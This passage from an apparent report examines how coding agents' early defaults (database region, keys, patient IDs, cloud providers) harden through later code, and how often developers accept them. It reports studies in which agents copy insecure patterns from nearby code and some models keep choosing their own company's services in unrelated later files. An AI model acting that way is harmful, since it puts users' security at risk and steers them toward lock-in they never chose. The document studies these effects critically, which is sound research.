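While the app writes bookings to both the old and new databases, the team can switch back to the old one without losing any. Once the app stops writing to the old database, each new booking makes switching back harder, and within a week the team would need to plan a second migration to do it. But the clinic is moving to get patient records out of the US, and writing to both databases keeps a current copy there. The owner should set a date for deleting the old database and its backups, and accept that the team can't switch back after that.

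| Step | What mainly makes it take longer |
|---|---|
| Map the structure | Code, and outside programs that connect directly |
| Write to both databases | Code, especially the number of places that save data |
| Copy the records | Data |
| Compare the databases | Data, and the number of different record types |
| Switch over | Outside users and partners |
| Keep a way back | Data stored twice, and slow-moving partners |

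A migration can take a long time even when the supplier stays the same. *MuleSoft's Online Migration on DynamoDB* (Jayakumaran) describes how the software company MuleSoft replaced a badly chosen primary key. DynamoDB had begun to reject requests, although the table's total traffic was well below the capacity MuleSoft was paying for. The key grouped records by customer, so one busy customer's records were all in the same partition, the unit of storage that DynamoDB assigns to a machine. Each partition handles at most 1,000 write units and 3,000 read units, regardless of the table's total capacity.

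The team fixed this by adding a random number to the end of each key. With *N* possible numbers, the records of one customer can spread over as many as *N* partitions:

maximum writing for one customer = *N* × 1,000 units

lookups needed to fetch all of one customer's records = up to *N*

A larger *N* allows more writing but slows some searches, so the engineers ran tests to find a good compromise. The new key also required significant changes to the app.

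MuleSoft wrote to both tables and compared the results each time the app read a record. The number of differences fell to zero as the new table filled up. The team then switched reads to the new table, watched for problems and deleted the old one. Jayakumaran reports that the project took four to five months and caused no problems for customers.

MuleSoft's records expired after 30 days, so the team could skip the copying step and wait a month for the new table to contain everything. The clinic can't do this because it has to keep its records for years. But MuleSoft handles billions of requests a day and could not tolerate any downtime, so the four to five months it took are not a good estimate for a small booking app. Human engineers also did that work, and coding agents may be able to do parts of it much faster.

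### Common defaults compared

The easiest precaution usually has to come before the event that makes the choice hard to undo, such as creating the database, the first registration or the first email to a patient. The last two rows show choices that stay easy to change.

| Default | What hardens it | When | Cheapest early precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database in a US region | Stored records, supplier limits and legal promises | At creation with Firestore, otherwise as records build up | Name the required country in the first request |
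| DynamoDB primary key | Supplier's limit | At creation, and costly once the table holds real data | List the searches the app needs before creating the table |
| Unencrypted RDS database | Supplier's limit | At creation, and costly once the database holds real data | Switch on encryption when creating it |
| Email as the only way to sign in with Cognito | Supplier's limit and existing accounts | At creation, and costly after the first registrations | Check whether any patients lack an email address |
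| Hosted login service | Password hashes that the supplier may not export | From the first registration | Ask about export before launch |
| Sequential patient IDs | Links, invoices and partners' files | When the first ID leaves the app | Add a random ID for outside use |
| Format of the laboratory interface | The laboratory's software | When the laboratory connects | Put a version number in the web address |
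| One supplier's file storage | Calls throughout the code | With each feature that handles files | Keep the calls in one shared file |
| Package with a restrictive licence | Code built on it and duties to existing users | When other people start to use or receive the app | List all licences before launch |
| Thirty-day logins | Almost nothing | Stays easy to change | Shorten them before launch |
| Button colour | Almost nothing | Stays easy to change | None needed |

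## How does an early choice shape the code that follows?

Many defaults become hard to change because later code depends on them. A month after launch, the clinic owner asks for a waiting list, then reminders, then a page where patients can download letters. The agent writes each feature around the choices already in place, so how it treats those choices affects how quickly they become hard to change.

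### Reading before writing

An agent that receives the waiting-list request usually starts by searching the project for something similar. It opens the file that handles appointments, which adds the file's text to the model's context, the material the model uses to predict what to write next. The file puts numeric patient IDs in web links, so the model is most likely to write numeric IDs too. The agent writes the waiting list the same way. When the owner later asks for reminders in a new session, the agent has no memory of the first session, but it now finds two files with numeric IDs instead of one.

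Existing code that an agent imitates like this is a precedent. Projects often need such imitation, because an app that handles patient IDs in five ways is hard to maintain. But code seldom records why someone wrote it that way, so the agent can't tell a considered decision from a default that an earlier agent picked because the request left the choice open.

### Precedent against preference

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly existing code influences agents that would otherwise do something else. They built a small task-management service in Python and asked agents to add an endpoint (an address where a program answers requests from other software). The agents could do this in two equally valid ways, and the hidden tests accepted both.

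The researchers used six such pairs of designs, including sending a task's ID as a number or as text, naming a field "project_id" or "projectId", and handling an error on the spot or passing it to a shared error handler. Two of the four agents ran in Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and two in Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol). The researchers ran each combination of conditions 15 times, each time in a fresh session, and the whole study had 5,625 runs.

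When Zhu and colleagues removed all the existing endpoints, the four agents chose the same design from each pair in 359 of 360 runs. They note that this design was always the most direct option, such as sending the ID exactly as the database stores it. They then restored six endpoints, all written the opposite way, and the agents followed the existing code instead of their earlier preference in 359 of 360 runs.

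The researchers also tested projects whose existing files mixed the two designs. Three of the six existing endpoints handled tasks, like the new one, and three handled projects. The table shows how often agents used the alternative design as more of these files contained it. In five of the six pairs, the alternative was the design agents avoided in an empty project. In the sixth, it was the one they preferred.

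| Existing files with the alternative | All six pairs | Five pairs where agents preferred the other design | One pair where agents preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 task files | 21% | 16% | 45% |
| 2 of 3 task files | 49% | 44% | 72% |
| 3 of 3 task files | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| 3 of 3 project files, but no task files | 4% | 2% | 12% |

Three task files influenced the agents far more than three project files did, even though the agents hadn't overlooked the project files. In all 45 runs where the project files used a different ID format, Sonnet 4.6 had those files in its context, and the conflict comes up in 22 of the session records. In the clinic's software, an agent adding a waiting list will probably imitate the appointment pages, even if the billing pages do the same job better.

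Which file uses a name can also affect whether the agent adopts it. Sonnet 4.6 adopted "projectId" in 11 of 15 runs when only the file that lists tasks used it, but never when only the other two task files did. Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect in the one pair tested, and the experiment doesn't explain why the list file had so much influence.

The figures for mixed code suggest what might happen over many additions. If a share *x* of *n* similar files uses one design, and an agent uses it in the next file with probability *f*(*x*), then:

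expected share after the next file = (*n* × *x* + *f*(*x*)) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The share falls whenever *f*(*x*) is below *x*. Suppose the clinic's owner has had two of three files converted to a design that agents don't prefer. With the 44% from the table, the expected share falls from 67% to 61% after one more file. If all three files already use the design, the expected share after one more file is about 99%. The code would therefore tend to return to the agents' preferred design after a partial conversion, but would mostly keep the new design after a complete one. This extrapolates from single additions to a very small program, but it gives the owner a reason to finish a conversion before asking for new features.

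The prompts in these precedent tests told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. The clinic owner is unlikely to type that, though Claude Code's built-in instructions contain much the same advice. Agents might imitate existing code less without such an instruction.

A direct instruction can override the precedent set by existing code. In a further test on two of the pairs, with two of the agents, every existing endpoint used the opposite of the design the researchers wanted. Without guidance, the agents never produced the wanted design in 60 runs. They produced a working result with that design in 38 of 60 runs when the request included a code sample, and in 59 of 60 when they had a written rule that took priority over existing code. On ID format, Sonnet 4.6 ignored the sample in all 15 of its runs, whereas GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 15. The agents seem to treat a sample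 as one more precedent and a rule as deciding which precedent to follow.

Zhu and colleagues checked their results in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote parts of the existing code to create each precedent, then asked agents to add a new endpoint. Agents followed the nearby code's error handling in all 945 working results that the researchers could classify, and its reply format in 355 of 417. Most of these 355 successes came from projects whose plain format the agents already preferred. When the nearby code wrapped each reply in an outer layer, agents did so in 148 of 210 runs, and Sonnet 4.6 never did in 30 runs on the Go project. A written rule in the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 of 120.

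All six pairs concern details of code, not choices of database or hosting company. An agent can switch from numbers to text in one endpoint without changing the others, but putting one feature in a different database takes extra work. Existing infrastructure may therefore constrain agents even more than these precedents did. Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that models almost never changed a program's service provider when adding a feature supports this.

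### Copying a known flaw

An agent might follow precedent only because both options are acceptable. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested a case where following precedent does harm. They gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in whether related code was secure.

In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 web applications in folders that already held other, independent applications. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4% compared with no neighbours. In the second experiment, agents filled in missing parts of five well-known C and C++ projects, at places where a mistake could corrupt memory. The share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure.

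The tasks in the two experiments differ too much to attribute the gap in results to location alone. But the gap fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents imitate code for the same job much more than code for a neighbouring one. Insecure neighbouring code also had little effect when its flaws couldn't occur in the new application. The agents apparently copied particular patterns rather than lowering their standards because the project looked careless.

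Lack of knowledge explains only some of the copying. Agents asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. These after-the-fact explanations may not describe how the model produced the code, but changing the surrounding code did change the result in the experiment. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not end it, and telling them to follow the existing style increased it.

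If the clinic's first page for viewing a letter doesn't check which patient is asking, the page for viewing test results may have the same gap. The owner could then fix the first page and believe the problem was gone.

### From one file to unrelated ones

A choice can also spread to code that has no technical need for it. Catal and colleagues designed VIBench's ten-file projects partly to test this. In one project, the first file writes entries to a hosted logging service. Later files summarise incidents, translate log messages, check text for unsafe content and prepare messages for search. Amazon, Google and others sell services for each of these jobs, and the logging service does not determine which to use.

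In one run of that project, Amazon's Nova Pro and two of the controls, DeepSeek and Grok, chose Amazon for logging. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four later jobs, while DeepSeek and Grok used other companies for all four.

The researchers took every run in which a model chose its own provider for the first file, then calculated how much of the later, unrelated code used that provider again. The last two columns cover only tasks in which the model and all three controls chose that provider at the start.

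| Model | Own provider in first file | Own provider again in later files | Same figure, matched tasks | Controls, matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.6% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9% | 79.3% | 81.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.5% | 77.8% | no matches | no matches |
| Nova Pro | 56.5% | 66.1% | 83.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 34.0% |
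| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 51.2% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 4.3% | 14.3% | no matches | no matches |

The 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is the highest figure, and the results for Qwen and Granite come from only nine and seven runs. A provider might also recur because it suits every job in the project. The matched tasks help to test this, since a provider that suited the jobs should have recurred as often in the controls' code. Of the five models with matches, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated their own provider much more often than the controls did.

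The table still can't separate the influence of the first file from a model's general tendency to choose its own provider. Catal and colleagues therefore supplied the first file for three of the models, with the file using Google, Amazon or Microsoft/OpenAI in turn. Later code used the supplied provider 78.2% of the time when it was the model's own and 50.3% when it was a rival, which averages 59.6% over the three providers. If the first file had no influence, each model would use the same mix of providers whichever file it received. Its shares for the three providers would then add up to at most 100%, so the average could be no higher than a third. The first file clearly affected later code, but when the models departed from the supplied provider, they chose their own about three-quarters of the time.

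Advance planning is another possible explanation, because an agent that knows about all ten files might choose one company for all of them. The researchers had the same three models write the files one at a time, with the full list of tasks either shown from the start or withheld. Withholding the list reduced repetition from 89.4% to 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 Mini (87.0% and 87.2%) or Nova Pro (65.4% and 66.2%). Planning seems to explain some of the repetition in Gemini 2.5 Flash and very little in the other two models.

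Repeating a provider may be sensible, because the clinic would have one account, one bill and one set of passwords to protect. But if the agent chose Google for storing letters and then for translation, reminders and search, leaving Google would mean replacing four services instead of one. Catal and colleagues warn that they measured which providers appeared in the code, not what anyone later paid to leave them. They call for field studies of whether these patterns lead to lock-in.

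### When the first code is the agent's own

Zhu and colleagues wrote the precedents in their experiment, as Sun and colleagues did in most of theirs. That an agent's own first default also binds later agents is a further inference, but a plausible one, because an agent in a fresh session sees only the files and has no particular reason to treat another agent's code differently from a researcher's. In Zhu and colleagues' projects where all the existing code used the design that agents preferred anyway, agents kept to it in all 360 runs, but this result can't separate the effect of precedent from that of preference.

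The ordinary VIBench runs are closer to the clinic's case because the models made the first choice themselves. But they wrote all ten files in a single task, whereas the clinic's owner will keep making new requests for months.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested that longer process with 15 models and 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. An agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later stage, a new session receives the saved files and a description of the next feature, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a program that searches Python code. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that tied the first version closely to Python has to rework it twice, which it could have avoided by allowing for other languages at the start.

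The researchers tracked how far a program's complexity became concentrated in a few tangled functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). They gave each function a weight and called the result structural erosion:

weight of a function = number of independent paths through it × √(lines of code)

structural erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions

Erosion rose in 77% of the sequences. In one, Opus 4.7 first wrote a 38-line main function that used a standard tool to read command options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines. The model had dropped the tool and written two nearly identical blocks for each of seven options, without moving the repeated code into a shared function. This is quite direct evidence of agents extending a pattern that agents had started.

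The comparison with people is less certain. Erosion rose over time in 53% of 473 open-source Python projects, and it rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. But each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit to a project can be any size.

Prompts that listed bad habits to avoid mostly made the code start out better, but it then declined at the same rate. One such prompt cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. GPT-5.4 was an exception, since its code improved from start to finish with that prompt. Orlanski and colleagues also found that erosion barely predicted whether the next stage would pass its tests (a correlation of −0.018) and only weakly predicted its cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted cost better (0.502), so some of the burden that seems to come from early design may come from the size of the program.

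*SlopCodeBench* doesn't record whether a particular first choice, such as a file format, is still in place at the last stage. To show that the first choice causes later ones, researchers would have to replace it in half the runs and compare what followed.

*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) compares how code develops under two program structures. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same 60 changes, each in a fresh session, to two versions of an app for a veterinary practice. In the version built with the Spring framework, a new business rule usually became another line in an existing function, while in the OfficeFloor version it became a separate function. The two versions ended up with similar amounts of complexity, but it was arranged differently.

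General instructions about structure also changed the arrangement of the Spring version 2.7 to 10 times as much as that of the OfficeFloor version, depending on the measure. Only a second AI agent that reviewed each change altered the OfficeFloor version's arrangement, and only in some respects. If this holds more widely, the first framework affects both where later code goes and how easily prompts can redirect it. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, but reports that agents worked faster and more cheaply on the more concentrated code, a result that doesn't favour OfficeFloor. As with the planted precedents, the agent did not choose the starting structure.

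Errors can persist in an agent's own code as well. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 features in stages without telling them whether earlier stages worked. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed 28.5% of whole features. They met a stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, and 22.6% when it had failed. Some features are harder throughout, which would produce part of that gap even if no error carried over. But Wang and colleagues traced inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed, and the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

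An agent has even less reason to revisit a design choice than an error, because the tests still pass. Older Claude models defaulted to Prisma as a database library and newer ones prefer Drizzle, so it should be possible to test whether an early choice persists, though no one seems to have done so. If precedent works as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a newer model extending a two-year-old Prisma app will keep writing Prisma code, even though it would choose Drizzle for a new app.

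### How hard the code is to extend

Inherited patterns matter less if the next agent or programmer can work with them easily. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared tidy and untidy versions of the same projects in 660 runs of Claude Code. The agent passed the tests equally often on both. On tidy code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text by which model use is usually priced, and revisited files 34% less often. Untidy code therefore made the agent modestly less efficient, at least on single tasks. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools that measure code quality.

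Studies of working projects disagree about how much damage builds up. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that had begun accepting changes from agents with similar projects that had not. Complexity rose by about 39% and automated warnings by about 18%, and both increases lasted. Larsen and Moghaddam, cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), found no change in the number of recognised architectural problems after Java projects adopted agents. Both results could be right, because a program's functions can become tangled while its main parts stay sensibly arranged.

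*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), the most careful test with people, found no clear penalty for extending code written with AI assistance. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java recipe website, some with AI assistance and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other participants, who had to extend it without AI.

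Those who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. Individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Code quality scores were almost the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

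Some participants also followed precedent in their code. The website's search function already contained a line that checked whether certain search terms were missing. When the second group had to add a search by cost, some attached another condition to that line. This produced a new overcomplicated condition in 18% of the programs that began with AI-assisted code and 3% of the others. The AI-assisted code led to fewer cases of another problem, passing too many loose values between functions (8% against 26%).

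Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, when most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT and none handed the whole task to an agent. The website's language, framework and overall design were already set. Participants only had to add a search option, which is much easier than replacing a database that a year's worth of features depend on.

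## How often do developers accept what the agent chose?

An agent's first choices would matter much less if developers usually replaced them. No published study appears to have measured directly how often they do, by listing the databases, packages and settings that agents chose in many projects and counting the replacements at release and again several months later.

Researchers should be able to count how often developers replace an agent's choices, because replacements appear in a project's history. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks agents' work in public GitHub projects, lists a merged pull request in which Amazon Q Developer converted an app from one set of web tools, Vite, to another, Next.js. Researchers could search for similar changes and check whether an agent had made the original choice.

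Even a complete count would not show how many people agreed with a default. Suppose that agents set up databases in a US region for 100 clinics, with these results after a year:

| What happened | Clinics |
|---|---|
| Owner changed the region before launch | 10 |
| Owner changed it during the first year | 5 |
| Owner considered the alternatives and kept it | 25 |
| Owner wanted another region but found the move too costly | 10 |
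| Owner never learned that there was a choice | 50 |

The default is still in place in 85 clinics, but only 50 owners knew about the choice, and only half of those were content with it. The 85% is the right figure for where the records are, but it is little evidence of what the owners wanted.

### Who decides what in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who makes the choices. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, which commands to run and which programming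 language to use.

Decisions about a database could belong to either group. Someone who asks for a hosted database has chosen an approach, while choosing the package that connects the app to it looks more like execution. The format of patient IDs might not appear on the list, because the model can only list decisions it recognises in the session, and nobody in the clinic's session discussed IDs. If the model tends to miss choices nobody discusses, the true share of decisions users make is lower than these figures suggest.

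The averages also cover many kinds of work. Only about a quarter of the sessions were mainly for writing something new, which is when an agent has the most choices to make. Leaving a decision to the agent doesn't mean accepting the result, and Anthropic could not see whether people used or discarded the code afterward.

### How much of the agent's code people keep

Acceptance was easier to count when assistants offered one suggestion at a time. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, a 2025 paper from that period, cites a deployment at the company ZoomInfo in which developers accepted about a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because an agent delivers a working app without asking about each part.

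*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agent-written code people keep. It used nearly 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. People deleted most of the rest, and agents overwrote some of it, typically after the user complained.

The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code and 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that people who leave all the writing to the agent may get better-targeted code or may examine it less.

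In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. That figure includes both complaints about a broken button and requests for a different database, and counts them the same. The volunteers were also early adopters, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. The clinic owner would be closer to another type, the "vague requester", who leaves decisions to the agent.

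Other researchers have followed agents' code for months after a project accepted it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. With every pull request weighted equally, people and agents modified agent-written lines at a 17% lower rate than human-written lines in the same projects.

Earlier studies had found that agents' code lasts longer than people's, about as long, or less long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far such results depend on the method by analysing one collection of code in 88 ways. For example, they counted lines or whole pull requests, and compared code within projects or across them. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain.

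The result for Devin, an agent that works more independently, depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 cross-project analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner. But one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so lines from the same project are not independent. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference.

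The larger problem is that lines of code are a poor measure of which defaults developers keep. The clinic could move its PostgreSQL database to another host by changing the one line with the database's address, and almost all the agent's code would survive. It could also replace thousands of lines to redesign every page and keep the same database. A study of defaults would need to record each choice separately and check whether it was still in place.

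### Approving a command

Claude Code's permission prompts give users an explicit chance to refuse, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. The percentage describes single commands, not whole projects. If a user had a 3% chance of refusing each prompt, independently of the others, then over 50 prompts:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

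Refusals probably cluster, so the real figure may be lower, but developers can approve a high share of commands and still object often to the agent's work.

A permission prompt also covers only whether the agent may run a command, not whether the developer agrees with the defaults it sets. When Claude Code asks to run the command that creates the clinic's database, the command may contain the region as a short code, or omit it and leave the supplier to fill it in. The owner who clicks "yes" wants the app to have a database and may have no view on where it should be.

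Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is a better place to notice a default because it may name the database before the agent has built anything. However, Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for rejection, and a user may reject a plan because it omits a feature or does too much at once.

To test how carefully people read permission prompts, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and put a clearly dangerous command in one of the prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the result to argue for fewer prompts. Still, if most people miss an obviously dangerous command, their approval of an ordinary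 one is weak evidence that they considered the database it creates. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' test also overlooked a replaced service.

Many users skip some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. In August, the company began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so users see far fewer prompts.

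Auto mode is a default, and Anthropic could measure how many people switch it off. That would give a real retention rate, but for a setting in the agent rather than a choice the agent made in the user's app.

### Checking before a commit

People who approve commands without much thought may still examine the code later. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 48% of 1,149 professionals surveyed in October 2025 agreed completely that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it, and another 27% agreed somewhat. These answers are self-reported and may overstate how often people check, and Sonar sells tools for checking code.

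The answers also don't show what people look for when they check code. In the same survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, so many are probably looking for mistakes. A developer could test the clinic's booking page thoroughly, find that it works and commit it without asking why patient IDs are sequential. The clinic owner can't read the code and can check only what appears on the screen.

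### Merging a pull request

In team projects, a maintainer often reviews an agent's work before it becomes part of the program. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. They selected 9,799 pull requests with human comments from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Maintainers merged 63% of them.

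The researchers then read a sample of 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a change or made one. The agent acted on reviewers' feedback in 7.7%, and reviewers added their own commits in another 7.7%. The record was unclear for the remaining 5.5%.

| Agent | Merged pull requests read | No visible change by or for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 167 | 99% |
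| Devin | 107 | 69% |
| Copilot | 49 | 22% |
| Cursor | 33 | 91% |
| Claude Code | 8 | 100% |

The gap between Codex and Copilot is too large to attribute to code quality without further evidence. Peralta and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects differences between projects, since some have stricter automatic checks and tend to revise work before accepting it.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it. The study does not use AIDev data.

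| Measure | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged pull requests that needed no revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| All pull requests merged without revision | 46% | 53% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Maintainers treated the two groups fairly similarly, so merging an agent's work unchanged seems to be ordinary practice in these projects rather than special deference to agents. The 54.9% is lower than the 79.1% in AIDev partly because Watanabe and colleagues counted any revision after the pull request opened, whereas Peralta and colleagues looked for a reviewer's involvement.

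Whether a project accepts an agent's change may depend more on the project's habits than on the change itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that agents proposed to make programs faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their previous agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. A project's record of merging agent pull requests separated accepted fixes from rejected ones better than any property of the fix that the researchers measured. One owner merged a fix after 18 minutes without a comment. In another project, which had merged only 2 of 14 earlier agent pull requests, a fix was closed after a week with no discussion, so neither case shows what anyone thought of the code.

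Few pull requests contain the kind of choice that matters here, though maintainers may well agree with every choice in the ones they merge. Twist and Zhang found that agents added packages in 1.3% of pull requests. At that rate, about five of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read would have shown whether a maintainer accepted a new package.

### Novices and experienced users

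We might expect novices to accept more because they know less about the alternatives. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies define experience differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%).

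That approach works best for problems a user can recognise while the agent is working. An experienced database engineer may see a US region in the output and stop the agent. Someone who has used Claude Code 750 times without learning about databases may have become faster at delegating without getting any better at spotting the region.

Experienced developers were also more likely to accept code from agents, according to research by Sarkar (2025) that Anthropic cites. They may write clearer requests and so receive code that needs less correction, or they may judge more quickly that code is good enough. Either explanation would make a high acceptance rate among experts more informative than the same rate among novices.

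The study of 400,000 sessions uses a third definition, the user's apparent expertise in the particular task. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert and about 5 per prompt from a novice. Experts gave the agent more work at a time, but also more precise directions. Of the sessions Anthropic rated as novice, 15% reached a verified success, such as passing tests or a commit, compared with 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher.

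The clinic owner could count as an expert by this definition. They know how long appointments last, which patients need reminders and what reception does when a doctor is ill, so they can direct the agent well and get a booking app that passes its tests. But that knowledge would not lead them to ask which region the database is in. The study measures whether people got what they wanted, so it could still count the owner's project as a success if they never noticed the default.

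None of these studies reports how often novices and experts keep a particular default. A study that did would also have to record whether they noticed the choice.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a default

If 90% of developers keep PostgreSQL when an agent chooses it, the default may have made no difference, because they might have chosen PostgreSQL anyway. Researchers in other fields deal with this by changing the default and comparing the results. For example, people in one group join a pension plan unless they opt out, while people in another join only if they opt in. Both groups have the same options, so if they are otherwise alike, a difference in membership shows the effect of the default.

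*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, each comparing an opt-in group with an opt-out group, with 73,675 participants in total. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

The effect varied a lot around the average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in 10 and a negative effect in 2. Effects tended to be larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users may well treat an agent's choice of database as the status quo, because the agent has often built the database before they see it.

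*The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had a stronger effect when people decided quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. It is hard to say which case is closer to the clinic's, because the owner has months to reconsider the region but may never spend a minute on it.

### A randomised test for coding agents

The same design would work for databases. Researchers could recruit people who want to build a small app and give them all the same coding agent. An instruction file would make database host A the default for a randomly chosen half of them and host B the default for the rest. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that agents would follow such an instruction nearly every time. Participants could ask for a different host at any time, and the researchers would record which host each app used at launch and six months later.

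The two hosts have to be equally suitable. Two companies that host PostgreSQL in the same region at a similar price would be a good pair. Catal and colleagues checked the alternative services for each VIBench task against the providers' documentation, so those services could supply other pairs. Documentation can't show whether an agent writes equally reliable code for both hosts, so the researchers should first have the agent build several test apps with each. Otherwise, people might leave host B because their app kept crashing.

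Suppose that 90% of people keep A when it is the default, and 85% keep B:

| Host at launch | A is the default | B is the default |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 85% |

The effect of the default is the difference between the groups in the share that ends up with A, here 90% − 15% = 75 percentage points. We can also calculate it from the two retention rates:

default effect = share who keep A + share who keep B − 1

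This has a useful interpretation. Suppose a share *s* of people stay with whatever they are given, and the rest choose freely, with a share *p* of them preferring A. Then:

share who keep A = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

share who keep B = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*)

Adding the two retention rates and subtracting 1 gives *s*, the share of people who keep whichever default they are given. In the example, *s* is 75%, and 60% of the remaining people prefer A. If the default influenced nobody and 60% preferred A, then 60% would keep A when it was the default, 40% would keep B when it was the default, and *s* would be zero. One retention rate alone could be high simply because the host is popular.

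The 75% would still combine people who never noticed the host with people who noticed and didn't mind. After recording each participant's final choice, the researchers could ask which company stores the app's data and whether the participant had considered another. Asking earlier might prompt someone to switch. A third group could choose between the hosts, listed in random order, before the agent starts, to show what people pick when they have to decide.

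The study would need about 400 people in each group to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 percentage points at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 55 per group would be enough if the effect were as large as the 27-point average in other fields. Recruitment should be feasible, since Anthropic's test of permission prompts had 1,053 participants, although keeping people in a study for six months is harder than hiring them for one session.

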